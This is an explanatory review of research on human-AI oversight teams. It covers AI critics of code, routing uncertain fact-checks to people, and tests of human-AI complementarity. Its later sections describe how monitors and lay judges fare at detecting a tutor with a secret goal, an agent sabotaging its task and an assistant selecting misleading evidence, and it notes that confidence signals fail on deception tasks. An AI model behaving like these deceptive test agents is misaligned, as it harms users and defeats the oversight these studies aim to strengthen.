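An invented bug harms training if it leads a contractor to give correct code a low rating. OpenAI acknowledges that its contractors sometimes made such mistakes after reading CriticGPT's false claims. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training data. Finding out would require training separate models on ratings collected at different settings, which they considered too expensive.

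OpenAI later addressed false alarms explicitly when it built a reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment to be worth more than it costs to check. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm:

expected benefit = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

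The benefit is positive when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug later would take an hour, the comment is worth showing when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If fixing it would take only 10 minutes, the comment needs more than a 75% chance.

Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. For automated checks during training, they recommend accepting more false alarms to catch more bugs, since no person has to read each comment. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on who receives it, and a human-AI team that is worthwhile in one setting may not be in another.

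### Limits of the CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues used short programs. The answers in their training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens (words or parts of words), and the critic never had to examine several files or search a whole project. They also did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point out in a single comment.

Neither set of bugs is representative of the mistakes ChatGPT normally makes. The planted bugs were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch, and contractors chose them partly because an AI critic sometimes missed them. An earlier contractor had found all the natural bugs, so that set excluded bugs that people could not see, which are the ones an overseer most needs help finding.

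The contractors were typical of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, but McAleese and colleagues accept that better reviewers could probably outperform the models of the time. They attribute the contractors' low scores mainly to writing fewer comments, then to not knowing particular Python libraries well enough, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. An expert working with the critic might find more bugs than the critic alone, because the expert would have more to add than the contractors did.

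Catching more bugs also doesn't guarantee a better final judgement. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues had generated many attempts at each problem to get a correct solution, but only one critique of each solution. They suspect the critic was too weak to find the faults in such difficult code.

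Another experiment applied the critic to ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a much lower rating in 6% of cases. This is encouraging, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading critiques, because the 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had already flagged as suspicious.

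### Reviewers who see the AI's comments first

CriticGPT's comments were already on the form when contractors began, so the experiment can't show which bugs they overlooked but would have found unaided. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) come closer to answering this with a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, and 29 developers reviewed the programs with or without a draft review by GPT-4.

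Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they worked unassisted or started from a GPT-4 draft review. The drafts alone contained 42% on average. If human and AI errors were unrelated, developers who found half the problems themselves and added those in the draft would have reached about 71%. Instead, developers who were given a draft focused on the lines it mentioned and found few further problems. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unassisted developers.

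Assisted developers reported more minor problems but saved no time. In a third condition, the draft correctly identified every planted problem, but developers still took as long as they did without it because they had to check each comment. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment can't exclude a sizeable effect on the number of planted problems found. The estimated effect is close to zero, but its margin of error extends from roughly halving the odds of finding each problem to doubling them.

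Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own. This would keep the developer's findings independent, but developers may not like it. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to receive an AI review at the start instead of asking for help when they wanted it. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and it doesn't show which arrangement finds more bugs.

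### Newer AI reviewers

People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human comments on 179 proposed code changes with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people did. It also raised many issues that people had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful. Combining the two would produce a more complete review, but someone would have to filter out the other 60%.

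Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret, because a developer can reject a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments. These two figures measure different actions and systems.

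OpenAI also uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, which could produce shared blind spots. Developers made changes after 46% of comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on the model's own code and on human-written code. However, the comparison includes only problems that the reviewer reported, so it can't reveal bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing.

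AI reviewers have improved quickly since CriticGPT. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested agents that can search a whole project and run its code. They collected 1,000 proposed changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In its five most important comments, the best agent, using Claude Opus 5, reported 71.9% of the bugs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, reported 47.7%.

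Yang and colleagues tested no human-AI teams, but the way they collected the bugs allows a rough comparison. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the project accepted the change. The other half had escaped review, and people discovered them later. The best agent's results on each half imply these numbers:

| | Agent caught | Agent missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers caught** | 398 | 102 |
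| **Human reviewers missed** | 321 | 179 |

The agent caught most of the bugs that reviewers had missed, but reviewers had caught 102 that the agent missed. Their combined findings would cover 82.1% of the bugs, about ten percentage points more than the agent alone. That gain depends on the test's mix of bugs, since Yang and colleagues chose to include equal numbers that reviewers had caught and missed. The count also leaves out false alarms and bugs that nobody found.

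People may have more to contribute on private company code, where the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to bugs that can't be recognised without knowing more about the project, and human reviewers who have worked on it may have that knowledge. But a team would benefit only if reviewers kept looking for bugs themselves after reading the agent's comments, and the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study mostly did not.

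## Fact-checking a chatbot's claims: the Google DeepMind study

Reviewers who start from an AI's comments tend to stop looking for other problems themselves. Jain and colleagues avoided this in the first part of their study by collecting human and AI judgements separately and choosing which to use for each item. The combination was right more often than either the people or the AI alone. The researchers then tested whether showing people some of the AI's work improved their judgements on the items left to them.

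Raters had to decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was factually accurate. Sophie Bridgers, one of the study's two first authors, said in a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that the team chose this task because false statements are already a safety problem, people find them hard to check, and whether a statement is true is more objective than whether an answer is good. She described the set-up as a kind of sandwich, like the earlier experiments with exam questions and stories, because the AI was better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers.

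### The sentences and the raters

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's question, the full answer and the sentence to check. In one illustrative example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The answer mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence to check correctly says that these elements fertilize algae.

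The researchers used single sentences because trustworthy reference labels were easier to get for them than for whole answers. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used the majority label.

The raters in the experiments were a different group, from Prolific, a website for paid studies. They completed a short tutorial, passed a quiz and could search the web. They could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the last three all counted as inaccurate. Saying they couldn't confidently assess a sentence counted as a wrong answer. The AI always chose between accurate and inaccurate, so this rule could lower only the people's scores.

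### How the AI judge reaches a verdict

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that skilled people had written. It checks a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, and a program confirms that they match the search results word for word.
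4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It gives an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is accurate.

Jain and colleagues ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and discarded the outputs that broke the required format, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the level of agreement became its confidence:

confidence = valid outputs with the most common verdict / all valid outputs

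There are only two verdicts, so confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. If 20 of 33 outputs for a sentence are "accurate", the AI's answer is "accurate" and its confidence is 0.61. If all 33 are, its confidence is 1.

This measure doesn't rely on the AI describing its own certainty. It can still fail, because a model that has learned something false, or keeps finding the same misleading web page, may give the same wrong verdict every time. It worked fairly well on these sentences, where the AI's accuracy rose with its confidence. Jain and colleagues say their routing method needs a well-calibrated AI, but for a rule with a fitted threshold, calibration matters less than how well the confidence scores separate correct verdicts from wrong ones.

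### Sending uncertain items to people

The routing rule used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and the people's majority vote otherwise. In the first wave of the study, this combination was more accurate than the AI alone by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.012).

| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
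| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI and people, combined by routing | 89.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same majority vote. With either figure, the AI is the more accurate of the two, so the combination still meets the definition of complementarity.

The rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. Combining the accuracies on those sentences with the overall ones shows where the gain came from:

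| | 280 sentences sent to people | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60.5% (169) | about 92% (1,513) |
| People's vote right | 71.3% (200) | about 82% (1,346) |

gain = 280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30 sentences

The difference between 87.7% and 89.3% accuracy amounts to about 30 of the 1,918 sentences. The confidence threshold worked because people's accuracy fell by only 11 percentage points on the low-confidence sentences, while the AI's fell by 32.

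The rule could not correct more than half of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and on about 125 of them its confidence was above 0.62, so no person's answer counted. Lowering the error rate would require either a better signal of when the AI is wrong or people who can match its 92% accuracy on sentences where its confidence is above 0.62.

The raters stated how confident they were in each answer, but the analysis did not use these ratings. Steyvers and colleagues had found that people's confidence ratings made human-machine combinations considerably more accurate on difficult images, so a router that used both the raters' confidence and the AI's might have gained more than 1.6 points.

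### Ten ways to show people the AI's work

On the routed sentences, people were already more accurate than the AI. Seeing its output could lead them to copy its mistakes, but it could also help them, because a fact-check can contain a useful quotation even if its verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested the effect in a second wave by giving separate groups of raters different parts of the output.

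One group received no assistance. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six more groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and those who saw the reasoning also saw the evidence. The last group saw a form of debate, in which one complete output concluded that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be misleading.

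Each group had about 72 people, who rated an average of 36 sentences each. The results below are for individual raters on the same 280 sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from unassisted raters was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (no clear change) | no clear change | no clear change |
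| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence (two groups) | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |
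| Debate | 64.9% (no clear change) | no clear change | no clear change |

A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unassisted raters instead of 67.3%. The lower number is probably correct, because it follows from the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

Search results with evidence were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy by eight points where the AI's verdict was right and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts agreed with more of its correct verdicts, but they over-relied on it despite the warnings and accepted more of its incorrect ones too. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters.

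Debate caused no measurable over-reliance, but it didn't help people where the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest form of assistance. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides. Another difference from the more successful debate experiments is that these raters could look up the facts themselves, while the judges in those experiments couldn't read the story.

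### How strong the evidence for evidence is

The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, and the best result had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong could be as high as 19%. Evidence alone was significantly better than debate and than a verdict with confidence, but not than the other six forms.

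The finding that evidence did no measurable harm also doesn't rule out some harm. Judging by the standard errors in the other conditions, the result for sentences the AI got wrong has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Evidence could have lowered accuracy on those sentences by about five points without the experiment detecting it. The finding that reasoning and verdicts together mislead people is statistically stronger, with p-values below 0.001 both with and without the AI's confidence.

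The researchers repeated three of the conditions, this time doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% and those with evidence scored 72.4%, a smaller difference than without the bonus and not statistically significant. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong from about 61% to 67%. But the AI's reasoning and verdicts still misled raters, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the over-reliance.

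### Why the best assistance depends on the routing

People usually do better with a reliable adviser's verdict than without it. The verdicts did little good here because routing had selected the sentences on which the AI was least reliable. Let c be the share of sentences the AI gets right, and suppose people respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the experiment:

accuracy with evidence = 0.793c + 0.640(1 − c)

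accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdicts = 0.86c + 0.45(1 − c)

The two are equal when c is about 0.74, and evidence alone is better below that. On the routed sentences c is 0.605, which gives 73.3% for evidence alone and about 69.8% with reasoning and verdicts added. If people judged all 1,918 sentences, c would be 0.877, and the formulas give 77% for evidence alone and 81% for the fuller output. A developer who tested both without routing might therefore choose the fuller output, even though it is worse for the sentences routed to people.

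Neither form of assistance would make people more accurate than the AI on the full set. By the formulas, people with either one would be more accurate only where the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. Without assistance, the limit is about 68%. These numbers are rough, because sentences on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people. But they fit Jain and colleagues' findings that assisted people who judged every sentence didn't outperform the AI, and that the best routing threshold in a later wave was never above 0.75.

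With evidence, people gave about 17 more correct answers on the 280 sentences, and about 14 of those were on sentences where the AI's verdict was also correct. Each of these 14 gives the combined system one more correct answer, because the human answer replaces the AI's on every routed sentence. They would add little in a system where people only advise, since copying the AI would achieve the same.

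### The combined system

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 264 people rated sentences with the help of search results and evidence. On the 280 routed sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Using that vote for the routed sentences and the AI for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from the unassisted raters of the first wave, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

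The combined system judged about 67 more sentences correctly than the AI alone, or 3.5% of the total. Raters completed about 14 sentences an hour, so five ratings for each of 280 sentences take about 100 hours, or an hour and a half for each additional correct verdict. The unassisted vote added only 30 correct verdicts, which works out to more than three hours each.

If one person instead of a panel judged each routed sentence, the combination would score about 88.7% when that person is unassisted and 89.6% when they see the evidence, based on the accuracy of individual raters in the second wave. One assisted person would do about as well as the unassisted panel did, with roughly a fifth as many ratings.

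Routing was the main source of complementarity in Jain and colleagues' results, although they describe the form of assistance as "the primary lever for achieving complementarity". Routing sentences between the AI and unassisted people already beat the AI alone, and without routing no form of assistance did. They also tried varying the form of assistance from sentence to sentence, depending on the AI's confidence. This didn't help, because the forms that worked better at higher confidence still left people less accurate than the AI on those sentences.

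### Raters with more practice

The comparison between 91.3% and 89.3% mixes two changes. People in the follow-up saw evidence, but some had also practised the task, because the researchers had opened the follow-up to everyone who had taken part in earlier experiments. The follow-up had no unassisted group to show how much practice mattered. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could be one reason for the high score.

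A third wave gives some idea of its effect. The raters came from the same pool but had more experience by then, and each of the four conditions had about 471 people. Unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Learning may not explain the whole rise, since accuracy would also go up if the weaker raters had stopped taking part.

| Wave and assistance | Individuals on the 280 sentences | Majority vote on the 280 sentences | Combined with the AI, using the vote |
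|---|---|---|---|
| First, none | not given | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Second, none | 67.3% | too few ratings | not given |
| Second, evidence | 73.3% | too few ratings | not given |
| Follow-up, evidence | 75.1% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Third, none | 74.1% | about 78% | 90.3% |

The 78% in the last row follows from the combined score. The third-wave raters reached 90.3% without assistance, one point above the first wave, despite fewer ratings per sentence (3.6 on average instead of 5.5). Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point difference between the follow-up and the first wave.

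The second wave allows a separate estimate of the effect of evidence, because its groups worked at about the same time and had no members in common. Evidence improved individual accuracy by six points on the 280 sentences, equivalent to 0.9 points on the full set, which is again about half of the difference. Neither estimate is precise, because voting can enlarge differences in individual accuracy, and practice and evidence may be partly interchangeable, in which case their effects don't add up.

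The third wave suggests that practice and AI evidence can substitute for each other, because evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the routed sentences (p = 0.647). At their best threshold, 0.7, practised raters brought the combined score to 90.7% with evidence and 90.4% without. This is probably because experienced fact-checkers already know how to find good sources, so the AI's search saves them less effort and prevents fewer mistakes.

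Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, now lowered their individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The practised raters were further ahead of the AI, which was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so they had more accuracy to lose by following it.

Berger and colleagues had argued that researchers neglect human learning as a way to improve human-AI teams. In this study, practice improved the combined system by making people better judges on their own. It also changed which assistance was worth giving, so a developer who tests an assistant on new raters should test it again a few months later.

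### Whether the threshold would work on new sentences

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same 1,918 sentences they used to score it, which they name as a key limitation. Reusing the sentences exaggerates the gain, and the p-value of 0.012 doesn't correct for this because it was calculated as if the threshold had been fixed in advance.

The exaggeration is probably small because the rule has only one adjustable number. In the third wave, the old threshold of 0.62 still produced a clear gain with new human ratings. The exact value also mattered little, since moving it to 0.7 raised the score for unassisted votes by only 0.1 points. However, the third wave used the same sentences and AI verdicts as the first. If the AI was unusually inaccurate on the low-confidence sentences in this sample, that would have inflated the rule's gain in every wave.

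Sampling error is a larger concern. In the second wave, an unassisted rater and the AI judged about 116 of the 280 sentences differently, with one right and the other wrong. If the first-wave votes differed from the AI in this way about as often, the gain of 30 sentences has a margin of error of about 21 sentences. The true gain from routing without assistance could then be between 0.5 and 2.7 points, before any correction for the choice of threshold.

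Later studies chose their thresholds on separate items and found smaller gains or none. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, and Shi and colleagues report an average loss of 0.3 points against the better single source. These studies also used different models and tasks, so the way they chose thresholds may not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues point out that the fact-checking study covered only one domain and one type of task.

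### How far to trust the reference labels

Trained fact-checkers made the reference labels, so the labels are a better standard than a single opinion. Jain and colleagues checked some of them by hand and found them very accurate. The researchers also discarded any sentence that one of the three fact-checkers thought didn't need assessment. This probably removed some opinions and vague statements that nobody could agree on, so the remaining sentences may be easier to judge than a chatbot's ordinary output.

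The fact-checkers and the raters may still have made the same mistakes. Both groups were people searching the web, and they could have trusted the same popular but wrong page. If the AI disagreed with them and was right, the study would count an AI error and a human correction.

If 15 of the 280 routed sentences (about 5%) were mislabeled in this way, the 30-sentence gain from unassisted routing would disappear, because correcting each label takes a correct answer away from the people and gives one to the AI. Labels are more likely to be wrong on the routed sentences than on the rest, since the AI's own outputs disagreed about them. It would take about 34 such errors to remove the 67-sentence gain with evidence. More experts could check for these errors by re-examining only the routed sentences on which the people and the AI disagreed.

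### Evidence from an assistant that may not be honest

When the AI shows evidence without a verdict, the person draws the conclusion, but the AI still chooses what the person reads. In this study, it wrote the search queries and picked the quotations. The software ensured that the quotations were genuine, but Jain and colleagues warned raters that the sources might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

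Genuine quotations can also mislead by omission. If a claim about a medicine rests on one small trial that a larger trial later contradicted, an assistant could quote only the small trial. In this study, the AI had learned from people who were trying to check facts correctly, so its poor selections were accidental. The small difference on sentences it got wrong, 64.0% against 61.5%, is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that selects quotations to hide an error.

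Raters could guard against one-sided evidence by running their own searches, as the unassisted groups had to. A developer could test whether they do by giving them deliberately one-sided quotations for some sentences with known answers. If raters are still right about as often as they are without assistance, they are using the quotations to help them search and still judging for themselves.

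## A test across nine datasets where AI outperforms lay people

Jain and colleagues found complementarity on a single fact-checking task, where the AI was about seven points ahead of the people's majority vote. In April 2026, Xu and colleagues reported testing the same approach on nine datasets, which they chose partly because AI does much better on them than lay people. Routing barely helped, as the best combination was right on 69.3% of the test items, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the people's majority vote.

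### The tasks and the participants

The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The nine datasets had 1,886 items. The routing tests excluded one dataset, a set of short factual questions on which the AI was almost always right. The other eight supplied 952 test items.

| Dataset | What the judge has to do | Test items | Human vote | AI | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
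| FACTS Search | Answer factual questions, often by combining several facts | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about a long story | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench | Solve logic and language puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer questions written for experts | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
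| Hidden Agenda | Spot a tutor with a secret goal | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot an agent sabotaging its task | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spot an assistant promoting false answers | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| All | | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% |

For the last three datasets, participants read a transcript and answered whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

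The 420 unassisted participants came from a Prolific pool of people with experience of evaluating AI. Three people judged each item. Each participant judged about 18 items in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per item. Three minutes is too short to read a QuALITY story, and people with unlimited time do better on such questions than the AI did here. Participants could also search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The "human alone" scores may include some AI help, which would make people's errors more like the AI's.

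### Three reasons for the small gain

Xu and colleagues tried three routing rules based on confidence. The best two each gave four more correct answers than the AI alone, three on FACTS Search and one on GPQA Diamond.

The first reason is that the AI was more accurate than the people's vote. Both were right on 390 items and both were wrong on 211. Only the AI was right on 266, and only the people were right on 85. The AI was therefore right in about three out of four cases where only one of them was, so a router loses accuracy by sending items to people unless it can identify the ones that only the people get right.

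People also had few chances to correct the AI, because they were right on only 85 of the items it got wrong, or 8.9% of all items. If human and AI errors had been unrelated, that number would have been about 148. Some of this overlap in errors arises because certain datasets are hard for both people and the AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, neither reached 20% accuracy.

Finally, the AI's confidence didn't reveal where people would do better. After rescaling to match its accuracy, its average confidence was:

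- 0.81 where both were right
- 0.77 where only the AI was right
- 0.65 where only the people were right
- 0.52 where both were wrong

A rule that sends people the items the AI is least confident about therefore tends to pick items that both the AI and people got wrong, so handing them over doesn't change the score. The rule sent people only nine of the 85 opportunity items. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5%, and adding people's confidence didn't raise that limit.

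### Confidence and deception

Confidence was least useful on the deception tasks. Across all the datasets, the best confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.81, but on the three deception datasets none of the 39 signals was clearly better than chance (0.5). Most of those signals require repeated answers from the AI, which Xu and colleagues had for only 30 of the 306 deception items. The finding therefore rests mainly on one signal available for all 306 items, which had an AUROC of 0.51. Pooling the three datasets may also hide a useful signal in one of them, because Xu and colleagues elsewhere describe accuracy on SHADE-Arena as rising with confidence.

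These tasks supplied 28 of the 85 opportunity items, although they made up only 19% of the test. Xu and colleagues consider them especially promising for complementarity. But two judges who guess at random on yes-or-no questions have an oracle ceiling of 75%, so the ceiling of 79.7% on SHADE-Arena is weak evidence that people and AI have different skills there. About two thirds of its transcripts were deceptive, so calling every one suspicious would have beaten both the people and the AI.

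The labels may explain part of these low scores. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as harmless if the agent completed its official task but failed at its secret one. A judge who noticed a failed sabotage attempt and called the transcript suspicious would therefore have been marked wrong.

The items on which people and AI disagreed gave better reasons to expect the two to have different skills. On Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation, such as a chatbot trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as disguised links. On FACTS Search, people corrected the AI only on questions that one search could answer. A router could use such differences, but the Hidden Agenda pattern comes from about 13 test transcripts. Xu and colleagues found both patterns after seeing who was right, so they would need to confirm the patterns on new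 items.

### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues tested two forms of assistance on 122 items where the AI had low confidence, since a router would send those items to people. A separate group of participants used each form.

With top-two assistance, participants saw the question and the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. They then gave their own answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They couldn't ask the AI follow-up questions.

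With subtask delegation, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and proposed an answer to each. The participant saw the original question and this list. Answers in which the AI had at least 80% confidence had a green badge, and the participant could leave them alone. The participant had to help answer the remaining questions, about two per item, which were marked in orange. The AI then wrote the final answer, so the participant did not decide the item as a whole.

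The table below gives the number of items each method got right, using the majority vote of three judgements for the human conditions.

| Dataset | Items | AI alone | People unassisted | Top-two assistance | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
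| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 36 |

Top-two assistance raised the accuracy of individual judgements from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The difference is only two judgements out of 366, so it is not evidence of complementarity.

Most of the improvement over unassisted people came from items the AI already had right:

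| | Unassisted | Top-two assistance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

People could have made about 24 of the 36 additional correct judgements by copying the AI's main answer. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. People tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

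Xu and colleagues interpret these results as over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, participants still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time, and were then right only 22% of the time. When they rejected both, they were right 28.9% of the time. But assisted people were no less accurate on these items than unassisted people, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters became less accurate when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The gains in the table's two rows differ by 12 points, but the margin of error is about 14, so that difference is also uncertain.

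When Xu and colleagues added routing to each condition, their analysis of individual judgements found all three combinations significantly better than the AI alone on these 122 items (p < 0.001). This is hard to reconcile with the combinations' scores, which were at most two points higher than the AI's. The analysis appears to count the AI's single answer to each item three times, once for each human judge, which would make the result look more certain than it is. When the analysis used one majority answer per item, none of the differences was significant.

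### Splitting a task into smaller questions

Subtask delegation worked best on questions that consist of separate lookups. For example, to identify a politician who joined a council in the year that two other events happened, a participant can look up each fact and let the AI combine them. On FACTS Search, participants using this method got 11 of 20 items right, more than unassisted people or the AI alone, but their two-item lead over unassisted people could easily be chance.

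Human input contributed little to the improvement on QuALITY. The AI answered nearly all the subtasks itself, and the method only matched the AI's score alone. On GPQA Diamond, the method did much worse than unassisted people. The AI sometimes answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, so none went to the participant, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

On the deception tasks, the method got every item wrong. One Hidden Agenda transcript shows how splitting a task can lose the question it was meant to answer:

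1. The question is whether an AI tutor is behaving suspiciously. The tutor is giving a user gardening advice while secretly trying to get them to click a malicious link.
2. GPT-5-mini divides the item into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which groundcover to plant and how to keep cats away.
3. It can answer such questions easily, so the interface has little reason to ask for human help. Across Hidden Agenda, only 4% of subtasks required a person's input.
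4. It combines the answers, none of which concerns the tutor's behaviour.

A participant reading the transcript might have noticed the link, but none of the subtasks covered it. The AI's confidence measured whether it could answer each subtask, not whether the subtasks together would answer the original question.

Getting all 17 deception items wrong is also much worse than guessing, which would get about half right. The method may often have produced no verdict on the assistant's behaviour. The result is therefore strong evidence against this way of splitting the task, but weak evidence against splitting in general. Xu and colleagues propose instructing the AI to ask whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of a conversation fits its stated goal. Another proposal is to show people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. Shi and colleagues later tested adapted versions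 of top-two assistance and subtask delegation.

### Statistical power and what the result can show

Xu and colleagues calculated from Jain and colleagues' results that 1,500 items would give them a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for the combination over the AI. They collected more than that, but only 952 were left for the test after they excluded the easy factual questions and reserved 40% of the rest for setting thresholds. The advantage was also only a quarter as large, at 0.4 points instead of 1.6.

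Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting the 0.4-point gain if the gain was real (its statistical power). At the usual 5% significance level, a test would give a positive result almost as often if there were no gain at all.

However, the study is more informative than the 5.4% estimate suggests, because that estimate is calculated as if the AI's score and the combination's score came from separate samples. Both scores come from the same items, and the combination changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse on only about 14 of them. Comparing the answers item by item gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the true effect is probably between a loss of 0.3 points and a gain of 1.2.

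The result is therefore reasonable evidence that this routing method would not gain 1.6 points on items like these, but it doesn't show that routing has no benefit. People may still have something to contribute, since a perfect router would have reached 77.8%. The evidence on assistance is even weaker. Where the AI was wrong, the effect of top-two assistance could range from a loss of two points to a gain of 13, and a gain near the top of that range would be valuable.

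A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain would need about 6,500 items, if routing changed answers at the same rate. *human ai complementarity for identifying harm*, a funding proposal by project leader Rishub Jain, puts the cost of the original project at about $18,000, 90% of it for human experiments. Collecting human judgements on every item in a test seven times as large could cost more than $100,000. But the routing rules used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items, so researchers could run the AI on all 6,500 and pay people to judge only the items below a fixed confidence threshold. They would learn whether that router works, but not how much human judgement could add on the other items.

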